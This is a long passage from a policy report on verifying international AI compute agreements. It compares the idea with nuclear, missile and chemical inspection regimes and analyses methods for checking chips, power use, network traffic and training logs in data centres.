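Uranium was less scarce than the plan assumed. Wu notes that in the years after the negotiations, prospectors found it where nobody had expected it. Chipmaking could also become less concentrated, but probably more slowly and more visibly, since a rival industry would need thousands of suppliers of its own.

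Civilian use is a much greater obstacle. In 1946 uranium had few commercial uses, and the authority could have supplied the commercial users itself. The only plants that had made material for bombs belonged to the American government, so the authority could have acquired them by agreement with a single owner. Today companies already own millions of frontier AI chips and use them for lawful and profitable work. A rule that made possessing a chip illegal would immediately put all these companies in violation. Illegal possession would also be too common to serve as a warning about a country's intentions.

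A possession rule for AI would therefore have to be narrower. It could apply to the machines and plants that make chips, which very few companies have any reason to own. It could also apply to clusters above a certain size, much as the consultants left small reactors in national hands. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues similarly sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents for undeclared clusters. Unlike small reactors, which could not be combined to produce a weapon, small clusters can be networked for a training run, although matching a site with 100,000 chips would take at least 6,250 clusters of 16.

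Existing chips also remove a protection the consultants relied on. They believed that a secret bomb programme, from the mine to the finished weapon, would require too many large and difficult undertakings for any country to hide them all. A secret chip industry would be at least as hard to hide. But a state that had already hidden 100,000 H100s would not need a chip industry. With only buildings and electricity, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days.

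## The record of inspection and shared ownership in arms control

The consultants of 1946 predicted that inspection alone would fail, but no international inspectorate existed then to test this. Several have existed since. Their inspectors have rarely missed a large violation at a site they had the right to watch, but they have missed entire programmes at undeclared sites. Governments have also left violations unresolved for years after inspectors reported them. There are fewer examples of shared ownership, nearly all of them European, and no owner has had the monopoly the consultants proposed.

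### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA's checks on civil nuclear material, known as safeguards, start with a declaration in which a state reports nearly every facility that holds nuclear material and how much each one holds (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Inspectors compare each plant with its floor plan, count and weigh containers, and send samples to laboratories. They needn't repeat the last count if the agency's seals on the containers are intact and its cameras recorded nobody touching the material.

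Even a false declaration is useful, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. Baker gives the example of Syria, which bought large quantities of the mineral barite and told the International Atomic Energy Agency it was for shielding radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The agency later concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

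At plants that process powders or liquids, inspectors draw up a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A material balance is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error. According to Baker, the agency aims for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive materials. If it also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, the smallest loss it can reliably detect is about 2.9 times the standard error of the balance. To detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, it would need a standard error below 2.7 kg. A plant that processed 8,000 kg a year with a standard error of 1% would have a standard error of 80 kg, so someone could take more than 200 kg and still have a fair chance of going undetected. Inspectors therefore also need seals, cameras and more frequent balances.

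The IAEA calls eight kilograms of plutonium a significant quantity, meaning approximately the amount with which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts if it had everything else ready, and takes these estimates into account when deciding how often to inspect.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Usual inspection interval |
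|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 12 months |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a paper from the Washington research group NPEC, quotes the agency's principle that detection should take about as long as converting nuclear material into bomb components. Monthly visits are too slow for the materials closest to a bomb, and even detection that met the principle would leave no time to respond. But the estimates of conversion time describe a worst case, in which the state has already built and tested every other part of the weapon.

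### Iraq's undeclared programme

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities. The British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament in November 1991 that the agency's reports had indicated no significant diversion of safeguarded material (Hansard, 1991). Iraq had nevertheless been trying to build a nuclear bomb. The IAEA later acknowledged that most of the secret work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre its inspectors were already visiting.

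David Kay, who led some of the inspections after the Gulf War, estimated that Iraq's secret bomb programme employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Early estimates put the programme's value at $5 billion, and later ones doubled that. Iraq hid the programme from inspectors, although the consultants of 1946 had thought such a programme would be too big to hide. The war stopped it before it produced a weapon.

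The inspectors' limited rights were a large part of the problem. Their agreement with Iraq concentrated on checking what Iraq had declared, and they had little information that could have led them to the building next door. Declared material was also at risk. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to turn safeguarded highly enriched uranium into a weapon. Inspectors came only about twice a year, so they might have learned of the diversion too late.

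After the war, UN Security Council resolution 687 gave inspectors much wider powers. One inspector described "dream conditions for verification" in *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, a set of interviews by PNNL, an American national laboratory. By December 1998 the inspectors had pieced together what the programme consisted of and dismantled it, according to an IAEA account that the Acronym Institute reproduces. Inspection alone worked under these conditions, but Iraq accepted them because it had lost a war.

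The agency then tried to get some of the same powers with states' consent. In 1993 it began a programme to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Additional Protocol, which Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* dates to 15 May 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must report on more of its nuclear industry, including mines, and let inspectors visit places it has not declared. Inspectors can wipe surfaces there and test the cloths for particles of nuclear material.

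Baker finds no known major failure under the protocol, whereas inspectors under the older agreements repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because few states are known to have attempted serious violations under the protocol and nobody can count the violations that remain secret. The protocol is also voluntary, so a state that plans to cheat can refuse it or stop applying it.

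### North Korea and Iran

The agency detected North Korea's violation quickly. North Korea admitted inspectors in 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Separated plutonium slowly produces americium, so the ratio of the two shows when the plutonium was separated. The agency's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over a number of years, and so may have had a larger hidden stock. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in April the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council.

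The response was much weaker than the detection. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's reactor and plutonium plant, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze, but they never established how much plutonium the country had made earlier. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month and tested a bomb in October 2006, more than 13 years after the board's report.

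Inspectors did not detect the enrichment plant Iran was building at Natanz, which an exile group revealed in 2002. The agency's original rule required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a state could lawfully build most of a plant in secret. A stricter rule, which Iran accepted in 2003, required notice as soon as a state decided to build. The agency and Western governments believe that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful.

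After the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, the council ordered Iran to halt some activities and then imposed successive sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A deal in 2015 suspended the sanctions. Iran applied the Additional Protocol without ratifying it from 2003 to 2006, and again under the deal until February 2021. Since then, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors have had no access to undeclared locations or to the workshops that make centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

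Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could still visit Iran's declared nuclear sites, and did so almost daily until June 2025. On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and Iran suspended cooperation. An agreement in September to resume inspections lasted ten weeks, and the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

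Just before the first attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kg. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors no longer know where it is. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that in November the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, still could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. By then the agency had been unable to check the stock for 17 months, and the table above gives a few weeks as the time needed to turn such material into bomb parts. Iran may not have the working plants that this estimate assumes, but inspectors cannot verify that either.

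The agency's statute obliged the board to report its finding to the Security Council. The board waited almost 15 months before voting 23 to 3 for referral on 9 September 2026. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the resolution's four Western sponsors described the delay as patience. Russia and China voted against referral, and since both can veto council action, the Arms Control Association considers a response unlikely. According to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026), the UN committee responsible for the sanctions was also paralysed.

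Military action was a far faster response, but the inspectors lost most of what they knew about Iran's nuclear program as a result. It also gave Iran an argument against readmitting them. In late November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Other governments considering whether to admit inspectors will have noticed that attacks twice followed the agency's findings.

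### Missile, chemical and biological weapons

The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, let each country station 30 inspectors outside a missile plant in the other. The Americans lived beside the Soviet plant at Votkinsk for 13 years. Baker explains that they could not enter the plant but monitored its perimeter fence. Anything large enough to contain a banned missile had to leave through a gate they controlled, where they measured or weighed it and sometimes X-rayed it. These checks were needed because the plant still assembled a permitted long-range missile, part of which resembled the banned SS-20.

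The gate monitoring left other factories unwatched, and it ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the violation and kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Here too the violation became known years before the treaty collapsed, and nothing the United States tried in between reversed it.

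The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for routine inspections of declared plants. It also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. The convention's executive council can block a request only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No member is known to have used this right. Syria joined in 2013, and inspectors later found gaps in its declaration and evidence that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. Even then, other members preferred special investigations to a formal challenge. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, suggest that challenges go unused when a great power backs the violator. A state that makes a challenge also risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and may invite a challenge in return.

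The 1972 convention banning biological weapons created no inspectorate. Negotiations to add one collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit a military cause until 1992. Western governments suspected the truth from the start, but they had no right to visit the laboratory. Most of what they learned about the wider programme came from defectors, beginning in 1989.

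### What treaties have in common

Individual cases may be unrepresentative. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for patterns in an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They compared treaties in which states inspect each other with treaties that use an international organisation's inspectors. The work came out of a two-day event in April 2026.

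In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases and used institutional inspectors in 4.9%. Treaties with more members used institutional inspectors in 47.4% of cases. This makes sense because two countries can easily exchange inspectors, while a hundred countries would need thousands of arrangements. An AI agreement between only the United States and China could therefore rely on mutual inspection, as the missile treaties did, without a new organisation.

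The analysis also found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. All ten clauses protecting national technical means, such as satellites, from interference were in two-party treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment. Satellites let the superpowers limit missiles without first agreeing on how many inspections each would accept, a question that had divided them in the 1963 test-ban talks.

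These figures cover what negotiators agreed to, not how many violations each mechanism caught. The difference in remote monitoring may also come from what is being monitored, since the IAEA watches stored material for years while missile inspectors mostly count launchers. The sample is small, too, since the published percentages are consistent with 2 of 41 two-party mechanisms and 27 of 57 others. Mechanisms from the same treaty, or from treaties by the same negotiators, are not independent.

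### Shared ownership in Europe

The closest legal parallel to the 1946 plan is Euratom, the European nuclear community that six countries founded in 1957. Article 86 of its treaty makes the civil stock of "special fissile materials", meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the community. Article 87 gives whoever lawfully holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, so a power company can use its reactor fuel much as if it owned it. Material for defence is exempt, and France, a founding member, tested its first atomic bomb in 1960.

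Euratom knows a good deal about civil nuclear material, but that knowledge comes from parts of the treaty other than its ownership provisions. Hiroshima for Peace notes that Euratom's inspectors check operators' accounts, in addition to the IAEA's inspections. Its supply agency has the right to conclude supply contracts, which reveals who is buying what. The treaty also allows the European Commission to put a company that breaks the safeguards rules under outside administration for up to four months, as it did with a German fuel manufacturer in 1990. These are inspection and licensing powers, and they would work about as well if the companies owned the material.

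Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and their joint company, Urenco, built enrichment plants in all three countries. The governments supervise Urenco through a joint committee, and each must consent to important decisions, including transfers of the technology. Besides shared ownership, each country thus gained a veto over what the others could sell and a close view of their civil enrichment work. The arrangement gave them no knowledge of enrichment elsewhere.

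Cooperation also spread the technology to more people. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he translated German centrifuge documents into Dutch at the Dutch plant. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copied designs and lists of suppliers, and used them to build the enrichment plant that supplied Pakistan's bombs. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Iran's first machines at Natanz were based on it. A joint project has to give partners and their contractors access to secrets that each country might otherwise keep to itself, although a purely national project can also have spies.

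France avoided this in Eurodif, an enrichment company it set up in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. The partners paid for a plant in France and were entitled to a share of its output, but the French kept the technology to themselves. Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake in 1975, after Sweden withdrew, and lent about $1 billion for construction. After the 1979 revolution, Iran and France disputed the loan and the contracts, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Its stake had given it no control over the machines and no way to learn how to build them. Eurodif protected its designs better than Urenco did, but its foreign shareholders were in much the same position as customers who had paid in advance.

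### What carries over to AI

Nuclear accounting suits AI chips because inspectors can count them exactly. What the chips compute is harder to account for, like powder in a processing plant. At a site with 100,000 H100s, leaving 1% of chip use unaccounted for would hide 365,000 chip-days a year, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors would also lack the kind of evidence that exposed North Korea. Nuclear work leaves particles that laboratories can date years later, whereas a finished training run may leave only records that the operator can delete.

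Resident inspectors could monitor the gate of a chip-packaging plant, as they did at the Votkinsk missile plant, since chips have to leave through it. This would be much less useful at a data centre, where a finished model can be sent out by cable.

Timing is the greatest difficulty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon 13 years after its case was referred to the UN Security Council, and the IAEA's board took almost 15 months to refer Iran after finding it in violation. A response that slow would come too late to stop a training run of 29 days. The parties to an AI agreement would have to decide on the response in advance and let a technical finding trigger it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues similarly propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger challenge inspections, so that no state has to make the accusation. But states would then argue over the trigger instead, and a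 great power might still refuse the inspection.

Inspectors would also need access to undeclared sites from the start. Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and the Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change over 6 to 24 months, so if an agreement widened inspectors' rights only after its first failure, the change could come several generations of models too late.

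The European companies provide little evidence on whether ownership would work better than inspection. None had a monopoly, so finding a rival plant was not proof of a violation, and the advantage that the consultants of 1946 valued most was never tested. The companies do show that joint owners learn about a plant by helping to run it, and that this gives more people access to its secrets. That wider access would matter more in AI. After Khan stole the designs, Pakistan still needed years of construction before it had any bomb material, whereas a thief with enough chips could use a finished model's copied weights immediately.

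## What inspectors can establish in a declared data centre

Inspection is most likely to work at a declared data centre whose operator lets inspectors in. The inspectors know where the chips are and can reach them to attach instruments. They still have to establish that all the declared chips are present and that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could count the chips today, but nobody has yet shown that the methods for checking what the chips compute would work against a state determined to evade them.

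### Counting chips and keeping them in place

Inspectors would first compare the building with its plans, to rule out hidden rooms, and then compare the chips with the operator's list. Each AI chip has a serial number, often burned into the silicon, which inspectors can read by eye or electronically. Seals and cameras, like those at nuclear plants, would save them a full recount at each visit. Scher and Thiergart think this work could begin immediately. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms from the published literature and also counted physical inspection among the few that are ready.

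A matching count shows that no chips have left the site, but not what they have been used for, because an operator can carry out a forbidden run without moving any chips. Seals also need a repair procedure, since some chips at a site with 100,000 of them will fail every day and technicians will have to open the cabinets.

### Measuring power and network traffic

A busy AI chip draws far more electricity than an idle one, so power meters show roughly how heavily a site is using its chips. Large training runs keep the load high for weeks. But climate models and molecular simulations can do the same. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

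Combining power readings with other measurements gives better results. Classifiers trained on records of power, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But the operators in that data were not trying to deceive anyone, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against an operator who disguises a run, for example by slowing it down or mixing other jobs into it.

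*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using power readings to check the operator's own account. If the chips use more time or electricity than a declared job needs, some of the computing is unexplained. This check requires a good estimate of how efficiently the chips could have done the job, which is still an open research problem. Errors in the estimate matter because 8% of a year's computing at the 100,000-chip site described earlier is enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Keeping the errors small might require a sensor on every chip, and therefore millions of sensors worldwide. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

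Network traffic contains more detail. Inspectors could install taps, devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second and use fairly open standards. Links between chips inside a server carry terabytes a second over proprietary hardware that would need redesigning. A tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to discard most of the data. Inspectors would have to work out from the rest whether the cluster ran only the declared program, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. If operators encrypt the traffic, the tap is useless unless they share the keys.

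### Limits on the links between chips

Restricting traffic may be easier than interpreting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. A group that serves users only has to receive and send text, but groups that train a large model together have to exchange gradients, which are corrections to every weight in the model.

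Suppose each group may exchange at most one megabyte a second with the outside. Serving 100,000 tokens (word fragments) a second at four bytes each takes 0.4 megabytes a second, which is under the cap. The gradients of a model with a trillion weights take up two terabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending them once at the capped rate would take 23 days, and ordinary training sends them thousands of times.

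The gap is wide, but training methods are narrowing it. Ansari cites research in which distributed training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, which would cut the 23 days to five and a half hours. The distributed training run INTELLECT-1 synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. As methods improved, the cap would therefore have to fall until it interfered with serving.

A single group can also train alone. At the rate assumed earlier, 128 H100s perform about 4.4 × 10²¹ useful operations a day, so they would take about 62 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but only seven and a half months to complete one of 10²⁴. Link limits therefore suit agreements with high compute thresholds. They do little to stop further training of a finished model, because this typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Their main advantage is that inspectors can check cables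 and switches without seeing any of the operator's code.

### Logs that an inspector can test

The idea of checking the computation itself comes largely from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). His scheme combines a log on each chip with detailed records at the data centre and a register of who owns which chips.

During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, firmware (software built into the chip) would briefly pause the chip and copy these weights to the operator's storage. It would also compute a hash of them, a short string that would change completely if anyone altered even one weight. The chip would keep the hash or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The weights would stay with the operator, who could not change the saved copy without the inspectors noticing. The pauses have to be random because the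 operator could otherwise load harmless weights just before each one.

The operator must also keep a transcript of every run, with its settings, its data in the order of use, and full copies of the weights at regular checkpoints. When inspectors select a chip, the operator must produce a transcript that leads to the weights in the snapshot. Two different runs will practically never arrive at the same weights, because there are so many possible sets. Inspectors can therefore learn from a genuine transcript which run the chip was working on, how large the run was and what data it used.

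An operator with physical possession of a chip may be able to defeat its firmware. Shavit therefore proposes that inspectors check a random sample of chips for the damage he expects most hardware attacks to leave. They could do this on site, or the operator could remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral location, which would keep foreign inspectors out of the building.

### Recomputation and ways to cheat it

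A transcript could be false, so inspectors need to test it. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Recomputation instead repeats randomly chosen segments, using a method called proof of learning that Jia and colleagues devised to settle who had trained a model. The inspector starts from one checkpoint, trains on the declared data for k steps, and compares the result W′ with the next declared checkpoint W. The segment passes if

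‖W − W′‖ < ε,

where the left side is the distance between the two sets of weights. The tolerance ε is necessary because the same training steps give slightly different results each time on real hardware.

Sampling greatly reduces the computing power needed to check a training run. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has 10,000 segments and the operator has falsified 5% of them, repeating 59 random segments gives a 95% chance of including a false one. Those segments contain about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could repeat in 17 days.

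The operator will not want to show its data and weights to inspectors. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection. The operator loads the data and weights, the cluster confirms that they match the earlier hashes, and only the test result leaves the cluster.

An operator could cheat by joining records of two different runs, leaving a single false segment that random sampling would probably miss. It could present one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. It could also submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with values prepared in advance. Inspectors can respond by testing every segment with checks that need little computing, requiring each run to start from verifiably random weights, and making the operator commit to its data before training begins. Shavit acknowledges that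 the existing tests are rules of thumb without a proof of security, and researchers have already broken some early versions. However, inspectors can choose their tests after the operator has committed to its account of the training, and they can keep some tests secret.

An operator can report correct results and still misstate how it used the compute. It might claim to have run a job five times when it ran it once, then use the spare chip-hours for something else. Inspectors would have to look for duplicate jobs and pointless calculations as well as wrong answers.

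### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If a share f of the listed chips is taking part in a forbidden run and inspectors check n of them at random, each check misses the run with probability 1 − f. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a run uses 1% of a fleet's chips (f = 1%), 299 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, whatever the size of the fleet. But a run of a given size needs the same number of chips in any fleet, so f shrinks as the fleet grows. The table assumes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that occupies 100,000 H100s for 29 days.

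| Chips on the list | Share misused | Checks for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 29 |
| 10 million | 1% | 299 |
| 20 million | 0.5% | 598 |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 2,995 |

Using fewer chips for longer helps the violator very little. With 10,000 chips out of 10 million, the share falls to 0.1%, but the run takes 289 days. As worked out earlier, that gives monthly inspectors seven timely rounds, and 428 checks in each would give the same 95% chance.

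The formula's most important assumption is that the list is complete. If the 100,000 chips are missing from it, inspectors have no chance of selecting one of them, however many others they check. Searching for undeclared chips is therefore a separate task.

The calculation also assumes that one check reliably recognises misuse. If a check on a misused chip succeeds only 30% of the time, f becomes 0.3 × f, and the number of checks needed rises from 299 to 998. More checks cannot help if they all fail for the same reason, for example because the operator can forge transcripts that pass the inspectors' test.

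The sample must also be random, and the checks independent. The chips in one server usually work on the same job, so checking all eight reveals little more than checking one. At the 1% rate used earlier, 299 checks will produce about three false alarms.

Detecting a violation early requires more checks per day. Inspectors making ten checks a day would reach 299 only as a 29-day training run finished, whereas at thirty a day they would get there after ten days and have 19 days left to respond. Early snapshots may not prove a violation, though, because the operator can say it meant to stop below the limit. Shavit therefore calculates the chance of detecting runs of at least twice the limit, and advises inspectors who want to act sooner to set their alarm at a fraction of the limit.

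He estimates that an inspectorate would need about 232,000 checks a year to have a 90% chance of detecting runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide within 30 days after they finish. This assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. At 1,000 checks per inspector, it would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. Epoch AI's data now cover about twice as many chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed for the same run. The estimate also leaves out the people who would run the trusted cluster and argue with operators about unclear results.

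### Separate devices and overlapping checks

Later designs try to avoid relying on chips that the inspectors don't trust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposed that operators install narrow-purpose verification devices in their data centres and that the parties jointly build a neutral data centre for testing. The devices would record hashes of all the network traffic. The operator would later send the underlying data, encrypted, to the neutral site, where computers would confirm that it matched the hashes, run the inspectors' tests and release only the results.

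A network device can be much simpler than an AI chip. Older chip plants could make it, and the two sides could examine it or manufacture it together, whereas nobody can check the full structure of a leading AI chip without destroying it. But hashes only show that the operator delivered the same data that passed through the device. Inspectors also have to make sure that no traffic went around it, so the design depends on physical inspection of the cables and continuous monitoring afterwards.

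Harack and colleagues describe an alternative that uses confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips. Such a chip keeps data encrypted while it works and signs a statement of which program it ran. The two methods could run in parallel, so a flaw in one would not necessarily defeat the other.

Baker and colleagues extend this idea to six layers of verification:

- security features inside the AI chips
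- network taps
- power meters and other physical sensors, combined with recomputation
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each complete layer would cover both declared and hidden computing, so a violator would have to defeat them all. However, the six layers are not fully independent, because network taps and physical sensors would probably both need a trusted cluster to analyse their data. A state that compromised the cluster would weaken both layers.

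The last three layers need no new hardware. Frontier models have involved many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini names 1,254. A state could still restrict a forbidden run to a small group of vetted staff, and automating AI research would shrink that group further. Whistleblowers are also most useful if they can speak to inspectors regularly in private, which a government planning a violation would try to prevent.

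### Readiness, cost and time

The published estimates differ mainly because they concern different hardware.

| Method | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Ready now, given physical access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Coarse power monitoring | Ready now | Ansari |
| Separate verification devices | Perhaps several months to design, build and deploy | Harack and colleagues |
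| A guard processor added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| New functions inside chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread | Ansari, citing earlier work |
| Recomputation of frontier training runs | Also 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread | Ansari, citing earlier work |

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Ansari expects the mechanisms that a treaty most needs to take six to eight years or more, because he includes the time for new chips to replace old ones. Separate devices would avoid that wait, but an estimate of several months for them excludes the software needed to interpret their data, which remains an unsolved problem. The five-year forecast seems possible if that research succeeds, but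 it is hard to defend as a schedule.

Serious work on hardware mechanisms has not begun on a large scale either. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for guard processors in 2024 and expected another $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. Replacing chips would cost far more. Four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Existing chip security features are a weak substitute for new ones. They protect cloud customers from each other, but a treaty needs chips that resist attacks by their own operator, possibly a state with a specialised laboratory. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module made by Intel. Ansari argues that inspectors can accept hardware that reveals tampering even if it cannot prevent it, as the IAEA does, because even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one. A flaw introduced at the factory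 would be more dangerous, since it would affect every chip and leave no signs of tampering. His ratings rest on his own reading of public sources, and classified work may be further ahead.

### Training, serving and reinforcement learning

Inspectors can use snapshots of a chip to help distinguish conventional training from serving. A chip that serves users should hold the same weights in every snapshot, and those weights should match a declared model, whereas the weights on a chip that is training change between snapshots. Inspectors can also repeat a sample of users' requests in the trusted cluster and check whether the declared model gives the recorded answers.

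Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving. The model attempts tasks, a program grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which looks like serving in power readings and network traffic. If four-fifths of the chips in a forbidden run generated attempts and the checks could recognise only the remaining fifth, the share of chips recognisable as misused would fall from 1% to 0.2%, and the inspectors would need 1,497 checks instead of 299.

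Snapshots would help because the chips generating training data have to receive new weights as the model improves. However, companies also update their lawful models and serve many customised versions, so changed weights would only be a reason to ask for a transcript. Transcripts are weaker evidence when the model generates its own training data, because the operator can't commit in advance to data that doesn't exist yet and inspectors can't require a random order for it. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the operator generated the data, but this test is less developed.

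Inspectors could miss some violations even if they could verify perfectly which model a declared site was serving. The operator could have an approved model answer millions of questions there, then send the answers to a hidden cluster to train another model. An agreement therefore has to specify whether computing used to generate training data counts towards the threshold, and inspectors would need to know where the answers went.

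### Military and other secret work

AI chips also run scientific and engineering programs. Inspectors can recompute parts of a weather simulation from its saved states, much as they would for a training run. They can also ask whether the work makes sense for the company that declared it. For example, an AI company that claimed to spend $1 billion on computing for weather simulations would need to explain why.

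Secret military work is harder to inspect because the state may refuse to disclose even what kind of program it is running. It could ask to exempt some of its chips, but the exemption would have to be small. If a state with a million H100s exempted 5% of them, the 50,000 unchecked chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days. Shavit accepts some exemptions, partly because firmware cannot reliably tell training from other heavy computing. His scheme then gives assurance only about the chips still monitored.

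Harack and colleagues assume that an agreement must cover even secret uses, which is a demanding requirement. Their neutral data centre could in principle test a military program and release only a pass or a fail. The state whose program was tested would have to believe that nothing else could leak from a building its rival had helped to design, which is a political obstacle as well as a technical one. They also suggest research on data centres in containers, which inspectors could check before the military moved them to undisclosed places. After the move, inspectors could not visit and would depend on seals and instruments.

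### What an owner-operator would see

An owner that ran the data centre itself would see more than a resident inspector, mainly because it would control the records. Its staff would write the code, schedule the jobs and choose the firmware, whereas an inspector has to test logs that the operator wrote and may have falsified.

Many of the difficult checks would then become unnecessary. Baker and colleagues point out that outside power sensors add nothing if you trust the performance counters on the chip, and that malicious code is less of a worry if you wrote the code yourself. The H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use and network traffic. An inspector can't rely on them because the operator might alter the readings, but an owner could use them as ordinary management information.

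An owner would also learn of a large run before it began, because the owner's staff would have to start it. An inspector who relied on monthly samples might not learn of a 29-day run until it had finished.

A resident inspector could close part of this gap if given the right to read the job schedule live, see code before it runs and order immediate recomputation. The rest of the gap would be the chance that the operator was showing a false schedule.

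The owner loses its advantage over an inspector if it rents the chips to others. Cloud companies own and run their machines, but mostly see which chips a customer is using, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the job takes. Ansari cites a finding that cloud companies cannot currently verify a job in detail without looking at the customer's code or data. An international owner that rented to private customers would need the same logs and recomputation as an inspector, unless its leases required access to the customers' code.

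The owner's staff could also deceive it. A few engineers loyal to the host state might disguise a forbidden run as routine work, and they would know which records to change. Member states without engineers at the site would have only the owner's word that this had not happened, so they would still want their own inspectors.

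## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

Instruments, logs and recomputation only help at sites that inspectors know about. Even with a right to inspect, inspectors can't search for hidden chips unless they know where to look. Nuclear inspectors had this problem in Iraq and Iran, and AI inspectors would often have to look for much smaller buildings.

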